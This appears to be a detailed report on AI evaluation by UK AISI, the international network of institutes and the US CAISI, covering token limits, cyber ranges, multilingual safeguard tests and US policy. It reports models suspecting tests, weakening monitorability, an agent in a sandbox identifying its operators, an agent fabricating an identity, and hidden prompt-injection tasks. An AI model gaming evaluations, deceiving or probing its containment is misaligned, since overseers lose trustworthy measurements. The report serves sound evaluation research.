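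The institute built a transcript-reading tool, Inspect Scout, with Meridian Labs, a company founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. According to NIST, CAISI advised on the tool's features and contributed to a joint paper with UK AISI and other evaluators on how to design and check such tools. In October 2026 UK AISI introduced Transect, another open-source tool, which helps testers follow an agent's work, decide which parts need a closer look, and check the resulting interpretation against the transcript.

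### The same model under a cheap test and an expensive one

An agent can keep working on a hard problem for a long time, so testers have to decide when to stop it. They often limit the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. UK AISI has found that typical limits are now low enough to make recent models look much weaker than they are.

In March 2026, the institute and the security company Irregular first reported that recent models do better on hacking tests when given more tokens. Extra tokens had rarely helped older models, which tended to get stuck early. According to the institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allowed. The models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

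In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the finding to other fields. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Results on a set of maths and academic questions improved by about 22% with a limit of 5 million. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. The institute thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

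The clearest numbers are for what the institute calls the 80% time horizon, the length of hacking task that a model has an 80% chance of completing. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human.

| 80% time horizon | Limit of 2.5 million tokens | Limit of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The most capable models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

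Suppose two evaluators test the model in the first row on hacking tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The first evaluator stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. The model's horizon at that limit is only 40 minutes, so it fails too often to look reliable. The second evaluator allows 50 million tokens, and the model should succeed at least 80% of the time. Neither evaluator made a measurement error, but the first could easily conclude that the model is not yet much of a threat.

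Low token limits affect long tasks most. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long job, and billions on a week's work. No model that UK AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, a simulated break-in that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Low token limits also hide some of the progress from one model to the next, since newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among the leading models released over the previous year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which shortens its estimated doubling time by more than a third.

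In the March results, each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would give a success rate of about 17%. If a company had promised extra precautions for any model that reached 25%, this model would trigger them only in the 50-million-token test. Raising the success rate another 5.4 points would require doubling the limit again, to 100 million.

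UK AISI warned that its March samples were too small to establish exact success rates, and that it couldn't fully separate the model's ability from the design of the agent software around it. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a curve can level off because of a time limit or a cap on the number of turns, as well as because the model has reached the limit of its ability.

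### Evaluators with little money

A single long attempt is fairly cheap, but repeated attempts become expensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, testing one model ten times on each of 78 tasks would cost about $7,800, and an evaluator may want to compare half a dozen models in several fields.

UK AISI can easily afford this on £66 million a year. A university group or small non-profit may not be able to, especially if it relies on free credits from a developer, as the Masakhane researchers did. The developer can then limit how capable its model appears, even if the evaluator makes every other choice.

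Low-budget tests also tend to make a model look weaker than it is. The error is largest for new models and long tasks, which are often what safety evaluators most want to know about. The institute warned developers and policymakers as well. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's concern that low-budget results could distort decisions about whether to release a model.

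An evaluator with little money can still do useful work if it publishes its token limit and presents the score as a minimum. It may learn more from running a few hard tasks with a generous limit than many tasks with a small one. Irregular has proposed tracking the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost is high under a tight limit because few attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. If money is short, a sensible limit is the one where the cost per success is lowest.

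UK AISI has also released optstop, a free tool that stops running tests once an estimate is precise or stable enough. The institute is working on predicting the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones, which would help small evaluators most if it works.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI's hardest hacking test so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the security design before the test.

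The Last Ones imitated a small, weakly defended company, and its designers had planted a route for an attacker to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network has stronger controls and no planted route. Its three parts, for corporate systems, administration and research, are managed separately. The protections listed in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) include a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks.

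The model starts on a computer connected to the network but has no username or password for the network. It must recover a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the research section, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. It is told only the goal and gets no human help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
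| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |

These are all OpenAI models, and UK AISI expects to test other companies' models later. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen them do in its earlier simulations.

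The result also supports the institute's warning about token limits. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million, which was generous in March, would have cut off at least half of its successful attempts.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended real company in some ways. No security staff or AI defender responded to the attacks. UK AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A router configuration mistake also let the models pretend to be inside the network and skip an early stage of the break-in. The NCSC's review of the design evidently didn't prevent that mistake. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, so an ordinary customer should not be able to repeat these attacks with the public model.

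Other features of the test could have made the models look weaker than they are. UK AISI says better agent software, more computing power or a human guide might improve these results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The evidence is strong that the two Astra models can break into a fairly well-protected network on their own if nobody is responding, but much weaker on how they would do against an active security team.

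Zero Energy also shows how difficult it is for the institute to keep its tests hard enough. The model usage for all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs probably cost a few thousand dollars at most, much less than five months of specialists' work. Now that two models succeed every time, the simulation can still show which is faster or cheaper, but UK AISI will need a harder one to find out how much harder a network they could break into.

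### Models that suspect a test

A more general limit on testing, which Rost raised, is that a model may suspect it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. UK AISI's pre-release testing points to a wider difficulty with oversight. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. These monitors are often AI models that review an agent's actions and written reasoning.

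If a model recognises a test and behaves well, the tester can't be sure that it would do the same in ordinary use. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, because a model that breaks the rules even when it suspects a test gives little reason to trust it elsewhere. Capability tests have a different weakness, because a model that fails might have held back on purpose. If it breaks into Zero Energy, though, it has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test.

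More realistic tests would help, but they are difficult to build. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sandbox on the institute's research platform and had taken precautions to keep the agent from learning where it was. OpenClaw still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

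UK AISI keeps many of its own hacking tasks private so that later models cannot learn them in training, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### Advice to developers without a mandate

On 12 October 2026 UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, turning from how evaluators should test models to how companies should develop them. The paper followed a speech on 22 September in which the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

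UK AISI argues that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing advanced models. It is especially concerned about risks that appear during development. A test shortly before launch may come too late for these, because the company could already be using the model internally. The institute's guidance therefore addresses gaps that arise while companies train and evaluate their models, as Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. The guidance sets out the technical practices and controls the institute considers most urgent and explains how it plans to develop them with companies and others.

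The institute says that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers and wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. Saying so may help protect its access, since companies might volunteer less information about unreleased models to a body that was writing binding rules for them.

The practices are voluntary for now, but UK AISI hopes they will later inform formal technical standards, which a government could write into law or a large customer into its contracts. Until then, the institute has to persuade companies to adopt them, which will probably be harder than persuading evaluators to use Inspect. Apollo Research saved months of work by switching to Inspect, but a developer that adds controls to its training process may face extra cost and delay, with no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

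## Joint testing exercises by the international network

UK AISI also spreads its methods through the international network of government institutes, which has published three joint testing exercises. The members ran these exercises to learn whether institutes in different countries would get the same result from the same test, and whether tests written in English still worked in other languages. They were not deciding whether a model was safe to release.

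### Founding and change of name

*UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported on the network's launch in November 2024. Officials signed a mission statement, and more than $11 million went to research on AI-generated content. All ten founding members still belonged to the network in July 2026.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade press noticed that it omits "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British and American institutes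 had dropped the word from their own names earlier that year.

Members give different reasons for taking part. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the network's mission as building trust in AI. CAISI, which hosted the San Diego meeting, takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). These aims might clash in a negotiation over rules for AI, but they matter less for technical questions such as how to score a maths test, which is roughly where the network began.

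| Exercise | Models | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: general ability | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025: safeguards | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia |
| February 2025: hacking | Mistral Large | English, Japanese, Korean | Britain |
| July 2025: fraud and data leaks by agents | Two unnamed models, one of them open | 9 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
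| July 2025: hacking by agents | Two unnamed open models | English | Britain, EU AI Office, Australia |

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot on a model from Meta that anyone could download. They used three public tests: GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems; SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text; and MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. They knew that GSM8K and SQuAD were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but this did not matter much because the purpose was to practise testing together.

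On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US institute measured a score of 96.4%, the UK institute 94.8% and the Singaporean institute 89.9%. Staff then exchanged code and logs to find out why the scores differed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the differences to how each team's software extracted the final answer from the model's reply and how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

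The SQuAD results differed even though nobody had made a mistake. The institutes measured performance by F1, which combines how much of a model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore's institute added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time tuning detailed instructions to the test, and got 82.7. The members concluded that it helps to report a range of scores from different set-ups.

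Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, all the worked examples were in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. Members suggested asking native speakers to help design fairer tests, and tried this in the next exercise.

### Ten languages in February 2025

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how the network's members tested two models' safeguards in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They started with 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Institute staff translated these or corrected machine translations, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Some languages got only part of the set.

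Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own testing software. Another AI model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and institute staff who knew the language made their own judgement. The published rates use the human judgement where the two disagreed.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English result. On average, one model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

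The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. These disagreements most often arose when the tested model opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway. In one prompt, the user has a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asks whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test needs and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human reviewer thought it helped the user go ahead with the test. Reasonable people could disagree about that case, and Vij and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators sometimes changed their minds on a second reading.

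Translation also left at least one prompt unsuited to local law. Canadian staff assessed the Cantonese responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The staff strongly advised the network to take local law and culture into account next time. The results also rest on a single run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers.

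Britain led a separate strand on hacking. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French test, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes this set-up but gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell whether the model hacked better in one language than another. The members reported that reconciling results took much less work this time because they had agreed on the prompts in advance and had all used Inspect, the British testing framework.

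### Agents in July 2025

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, the network's largest. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents used simulated tools, so a tool for sending money did not actually send any. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others included a malicious instruction hidden in a file that the agent had to read for an ordinary job. A third group looked innocent but carried a risk, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

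As agents, the larger model passed an average of 46% of tasks across the languages and the smaller one 23%, and neither passed more than 57% in any language. These rates are far below those for conversation in the February exercise, although Seah and colleagues warn that the models and subjects differed.

The pass rate is also hard to interpret because it mixes safety with competence. An agent failed an innocent task if it could not use the tools, which happened in about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. Canadian staff found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they could not use the Farsi tools well enough to carry the instructions out. The Canadians expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. In Korean, by contrast, the agents did worse than in English. South Korean staff compared 239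 pairs of results and found 50 in which an agent passed in English and failed in Korean, and nine in which it failed in English and passed in Korean.

Some agents detected that their test environment was simulated. One made up a false identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number, and then wrote that people should use such simulations responsibly.

Singapore used two AI judges this time. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, if an agent began a harmful task and paused to ask a question, human reviewers failed it for starting, but a judge might pass it because the task was unfinished.

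The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that three members ran the tests in the hacking strand, which Britain led. They varied the agents' instructions, tools, token limits and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The choice of test affected the results more than any of these changes. The two models solved about 8% and 10% of Cybench tasks, but 57% and 68% of tasks in an easier set called Intercode. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. Seah and colleagues warned that this result might not hold for more capable models, and in 2026 UK AISI found that a higher limit did make a difference with newer ones.

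The hacking tests also had faults. One task told the agents to read a file called encrypt.txt when its real name was encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The closing recommendations also mistakenly say that higher temperatures hurt Model F's performance, when the detailed results show that they hurt Model E's.

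The United States took no part in this exercise, although the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written. The public accounts contain no explanation for its absence from the tests. The United States had not left the network, since the Australian government lists American representatives among the attendees at the network's meeting that July. Kenya worked on the exercise but does not appear on the list of attendees.

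### What the members share

Members gain most from sharing translation work. An institute that translates and checks a test in one or two languages gets the test in nine or ten. For the July exercise, members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. The tools were especially difficult because changing a name in one place could break the code in another. Members also share scoring guides, software for calculating results, and the time of staff who read the agents' logs. Singapore put the February test sets in Moonshot's public code library, so people outside the network can use them.

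The exercises have not given members access to unreleased models. Every model the members named was open for anyone to download. Staff from Kenya or Canada can learn to run better tests, but they do not get the early access to new systems that developers give UK AISI. Britain and the United States shared unreleased models under a separate arrangement, which came under strain in autumn 2026 when the American government sought to keep new models from British testers.

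The network has no shared computing power. Singapore or Britain usually ran the main tests on its own systems and sent the results to other members for analysis.

### Who controls a joint test

Adan and colleagues examined whether taking part in these exercises gives an institute any authority over them. They recorded each institute's role in each exercise separately, which produced 29 records because the United States missed the third exercise. They coded each record for two kinds of authority. Design authority covers the choice of harms, tasks and scoring methods. Infrastructure authority covers control of the models, computing power and other resources behind a test. For these exercises, they judged infrastructure authority by whether and how an institute ran the models. Three researchers coded the material independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

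The table shows how many exercises each institute had each role in, according to Adan and colleagues. The last column counts exercises that an institute led or supplied with new tasks, measures or test variations.

| Institute | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
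| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya's role grew between February and July 2025 but never included running them. In February its staff reviewed the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis. In July they also created ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, some of which involved the Kenyan mobile payment service M-Pesa. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Of the four non-lead institutes that designed new parts of the July exercise, only Kenya did not run a model.

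Canada also has no recorded model runs, so national wealth does not explain which countries have them. Canadian staff did the translation, review and analysis for Cantonese and Farsi, much as Kenyan staff did for Kiswahili.

Adan and colleagues also point out that the AI judges were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring. They do not claim that this division of authority caused the errors. The Hindi results are some evidence that it did not, since Singapore both built the scoring system and reviewed those results. A judge model's weakness in a language may matter more than who controls the scoring.

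The 29 records provide limited information. The pilot's report named only the three leading institutes, so the other seven records from that exercise are effectively blank. Later reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail than the other institutes' work, and official accounts do not always agree. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as one of the leaders in July, but Adan and colleagues, working from the full report, class it as a contributor. Most importantly, the records do not show whether an institute chose its role. Canada, for example, may have preferred to spend its staff's time on analysis.

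Having one institute run all the tests also makes the results easier to compare. In the pilot, three teams using their own set-ups got GSM8K scores more than six points apart. If nine institutes each tested their own language in their own way, a gap between the Farsi and French scores might come from differences in software. Running all the languages on one platform makes this much less likely, but it leaves the platform's owner in control of the testing.

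Adan and colleagues suggest that each participant should lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and should get models and computing power directly. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and keep using the tests they helped build. The results could still be comparable. Kenya, for instance, could lead a strand on payment fraud and run it in every language on software that all members had agreed on.

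Members that did not lead still had some influence over the methods. After the February exercise, reviewers asked Singapore to hide the AI judge's verdicts from them so that these would not sway their own, and Singapore did so in July. France wrote an alternative set of instructions for the judge and tried it on a model it ran itself. For the Hindi version of the Kenyan tasks, Singapore replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money, the kind of local adaptation the Canadians had requested. But these changes depended on the leader's agreement. Kenya has no documented right to rerun the July tests, and it would need its own computing power to rerun even the public February set.

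### Guidance instead of a fourth exercise

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025. In 2026 the network produced written guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that members agreed on in February. For example, evaluators should state what a test is for, describe it well enough for others to repeat, and consider different languages and cultures. Members had not settled how much sensitive detail to publish or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. NIST said the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guide to automated tests.

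The network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, completed its first full guide in time for a July meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) is for private evaluators who use existing tests. Some of its advice matches what members had learned from the exercises. It advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. It also advises them to score every model in the same way, but allows them to adapt the prompts to each model if they want to see the best it can do.

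The guide mainly covers capability tests. It leaves out agents, red-teaming, tests of a model's tendencies, and studies of how much a model helps a human. It also does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results. The guide leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, which is a serious gap for evaluators with little money.

Canada has had more say over this guidance than one might expect from its record in the exercises. Its institute wrote a paper for the Seoul meeting arguing that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but keep dangerous test questions and jailbreak techniques private. The French institute advised evaluators with few resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, then run a light version and test further only if they find something. AISI reports that the members will next work on guidance for testing agents.

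AI companies have taken some notice of the joint tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, cited the February multilingual results in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), its brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks in different languages. The citation does not show that any company changed a model, and the 2025 exercises put little public pressure on companies to do so because the members never revealed which model received which score.

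## The American centre from 2025: new mandate, classified tests and unpublished results

The United States did not take part in the network's July 2025 exercise. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had renamed the American institute CAISI and changed its job somewhat. Since then, CAISI has reached agreements with more companies and tested more models. But other agencies have taken charge of the government's classified hacking tests, and CAISI has stopped publishing its results.

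### From safety to national security

The institute's future looked uncertain from the start of Donald Trump's second term. In February 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, was among those expecting staff cuts. He thought the cuts would save a trivial amount of money and leave the country without its means of spotting when AI was likely to create nuclear and biological risks (Fortune, 2025).

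The institute survived but lost the word "safety" from its name. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He did not need Congress's approval because no law had established the institute.

CAISI is the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing, joint research and best practices. Its tests focus on national security, and it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies who give feedback on that work.

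The centre kept testing models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely. Early on, it had been expected to turn from making AI safer to speeding it up, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The subjects of its tests also changed less than its new name implied, because the institute's 2024 tests had mostly covered hacking, biology and safeguards, which fit easily under national security.

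### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, both before and after release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the access that CAISI gets:

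- Developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed.
- Staff from other government agencies may take part in the tests.
- Testing can take place in classified settings, where staff can use information that they could not take into an ordinary laboratory.

The announcement gives no minimum testing period and does not mention access to a model's inner workings. Any changes a company makes to its product as a result are voluntary.

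By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a lot for an institute with such a small budget, but the number is hard to interpret because NIST did not list the models or say how many tests were done before release or how thorough each one was.

The Commerce Department soon removed the announcement from its website. Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the link had stopped working by 11 May and later led to CAISI's site. The department did not immediately explain the removal. NIST kept a copy online.

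CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days in April 2026 before the administration reportedly pushed him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The Commerce Department told CyberScoop that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would serve as acting head, but did not say why Fall had left. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

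Reuters reported that a senior Commerce official had told the news site The Information that in about April Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after his administration debated how closely to supervise advanced AI. He had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but postponed the signing that day, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered making government reviews mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. Tech Policy Press noted that some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI".

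The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to selected partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following process:

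1. Three agencies develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at advanced cyber operations. They are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian systems.
2. The agencies set a threshold on these tests. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting CISA, two White House officials and others in the Department of War.
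3. A developer can ask the government whether a model that it is still developing would qualify.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early, partly to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

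The order gave the agencies 60 days to design all this. Developers do not have to take part.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. Suppose a company gives a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government could test it throughout September, and the company would have October to fix any faults. This would be a great improvement on the days that UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 30 days is the maximum under the order, so the government could get less.

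The tests measure only cyber ability. A model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, and the order would give the agencies no reason to ask for it.

The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director sets the threshold, decides which models have reached it, or does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both roles. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, because the criteria are secret. The firm also warns that a voluntary scheme can become an expected standard once most large companies have joined, because any company that stays out may face informal pressure.

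One clause states that nothing in the section on the scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. But the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the government used one of those powers ten days later.

On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Amrith Ramkumar, a technology policy reporter at The Wall Street Journal, told PBS that this was the first known case of the government effectively telling a leading AI company to shut off its models. A developer that volunteers for every step of the new process could therefore still face a compulsory order from another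 part of the government.

### What the order left to CAISI

The order does not mention CAISI. The three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, when they design the tests and the voluntary framework. BGR found that the May draft had left out even this role. The signed order does not require the NSA director to consult the commerce secretary or NIST about covered models.

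CAISI kept its agreements with the five developers, so it could continue testing for dangers that the order does not cover, such as chemical and biological weapons. It could also contribute to the cyber tests if the NSA wanted its help. The three agencies may well need that help. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, noted that CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump and had had no Senate-confirmed leader since he took office.

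### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. A footnote in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the article, Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", as the source.

According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources told Ramkumar that Cairncross was one of the officials behind the pause, which would apply while the agencies carried out the executive order. If The Information's account is also right, Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI when he gave the instruction. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials also complained that the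 order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the halt, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Gizmodo and Budd both relied on the Journal's article, so they don't independently confirm it. Stronger evidence came in November, when ABC News carried an Associated Press report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The halt was still in place then, although the agencies had finished the voluntary framework, a large part of the work that was supposed to explain the halt, in August.

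Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and companies build better tests, and he gave CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models as an example of useful published research. He also called the NSA's expertise critical and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together.

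According to the Associated Press report, members of Congress asked about the missing reports in August, and OpenAI called for more money and support for CAISI. OpenAI has its own interest in supporting the centre, since a civilian body that tests by agreement is probably an easier partner than an intelligence agency with secret criteria.

CAISI had published little about American models since the two joint reports of 2024, so the halt removed less information about them than it might seem. Some of the centre's work still became public, including the DualChem chemistry test, which CAISI helped to develop and Scale AI published in October. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate AI Technology Evaluation programme, which NIST launched in July to grade models in selected areas. But neither the test nor the programme replaces reports from CAISI, which tests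 unreleased models with their safeguards removed.

### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies completed the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. The White House had discussed the details with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited to discuss the tests and upcoming models. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reported that the government had not released the document and had classified the benchmarks and thresholds. A White House official would not say how the government would disclose results, which measures it would use or when the scheme would start. Officials were still negotiating these points with the companies.

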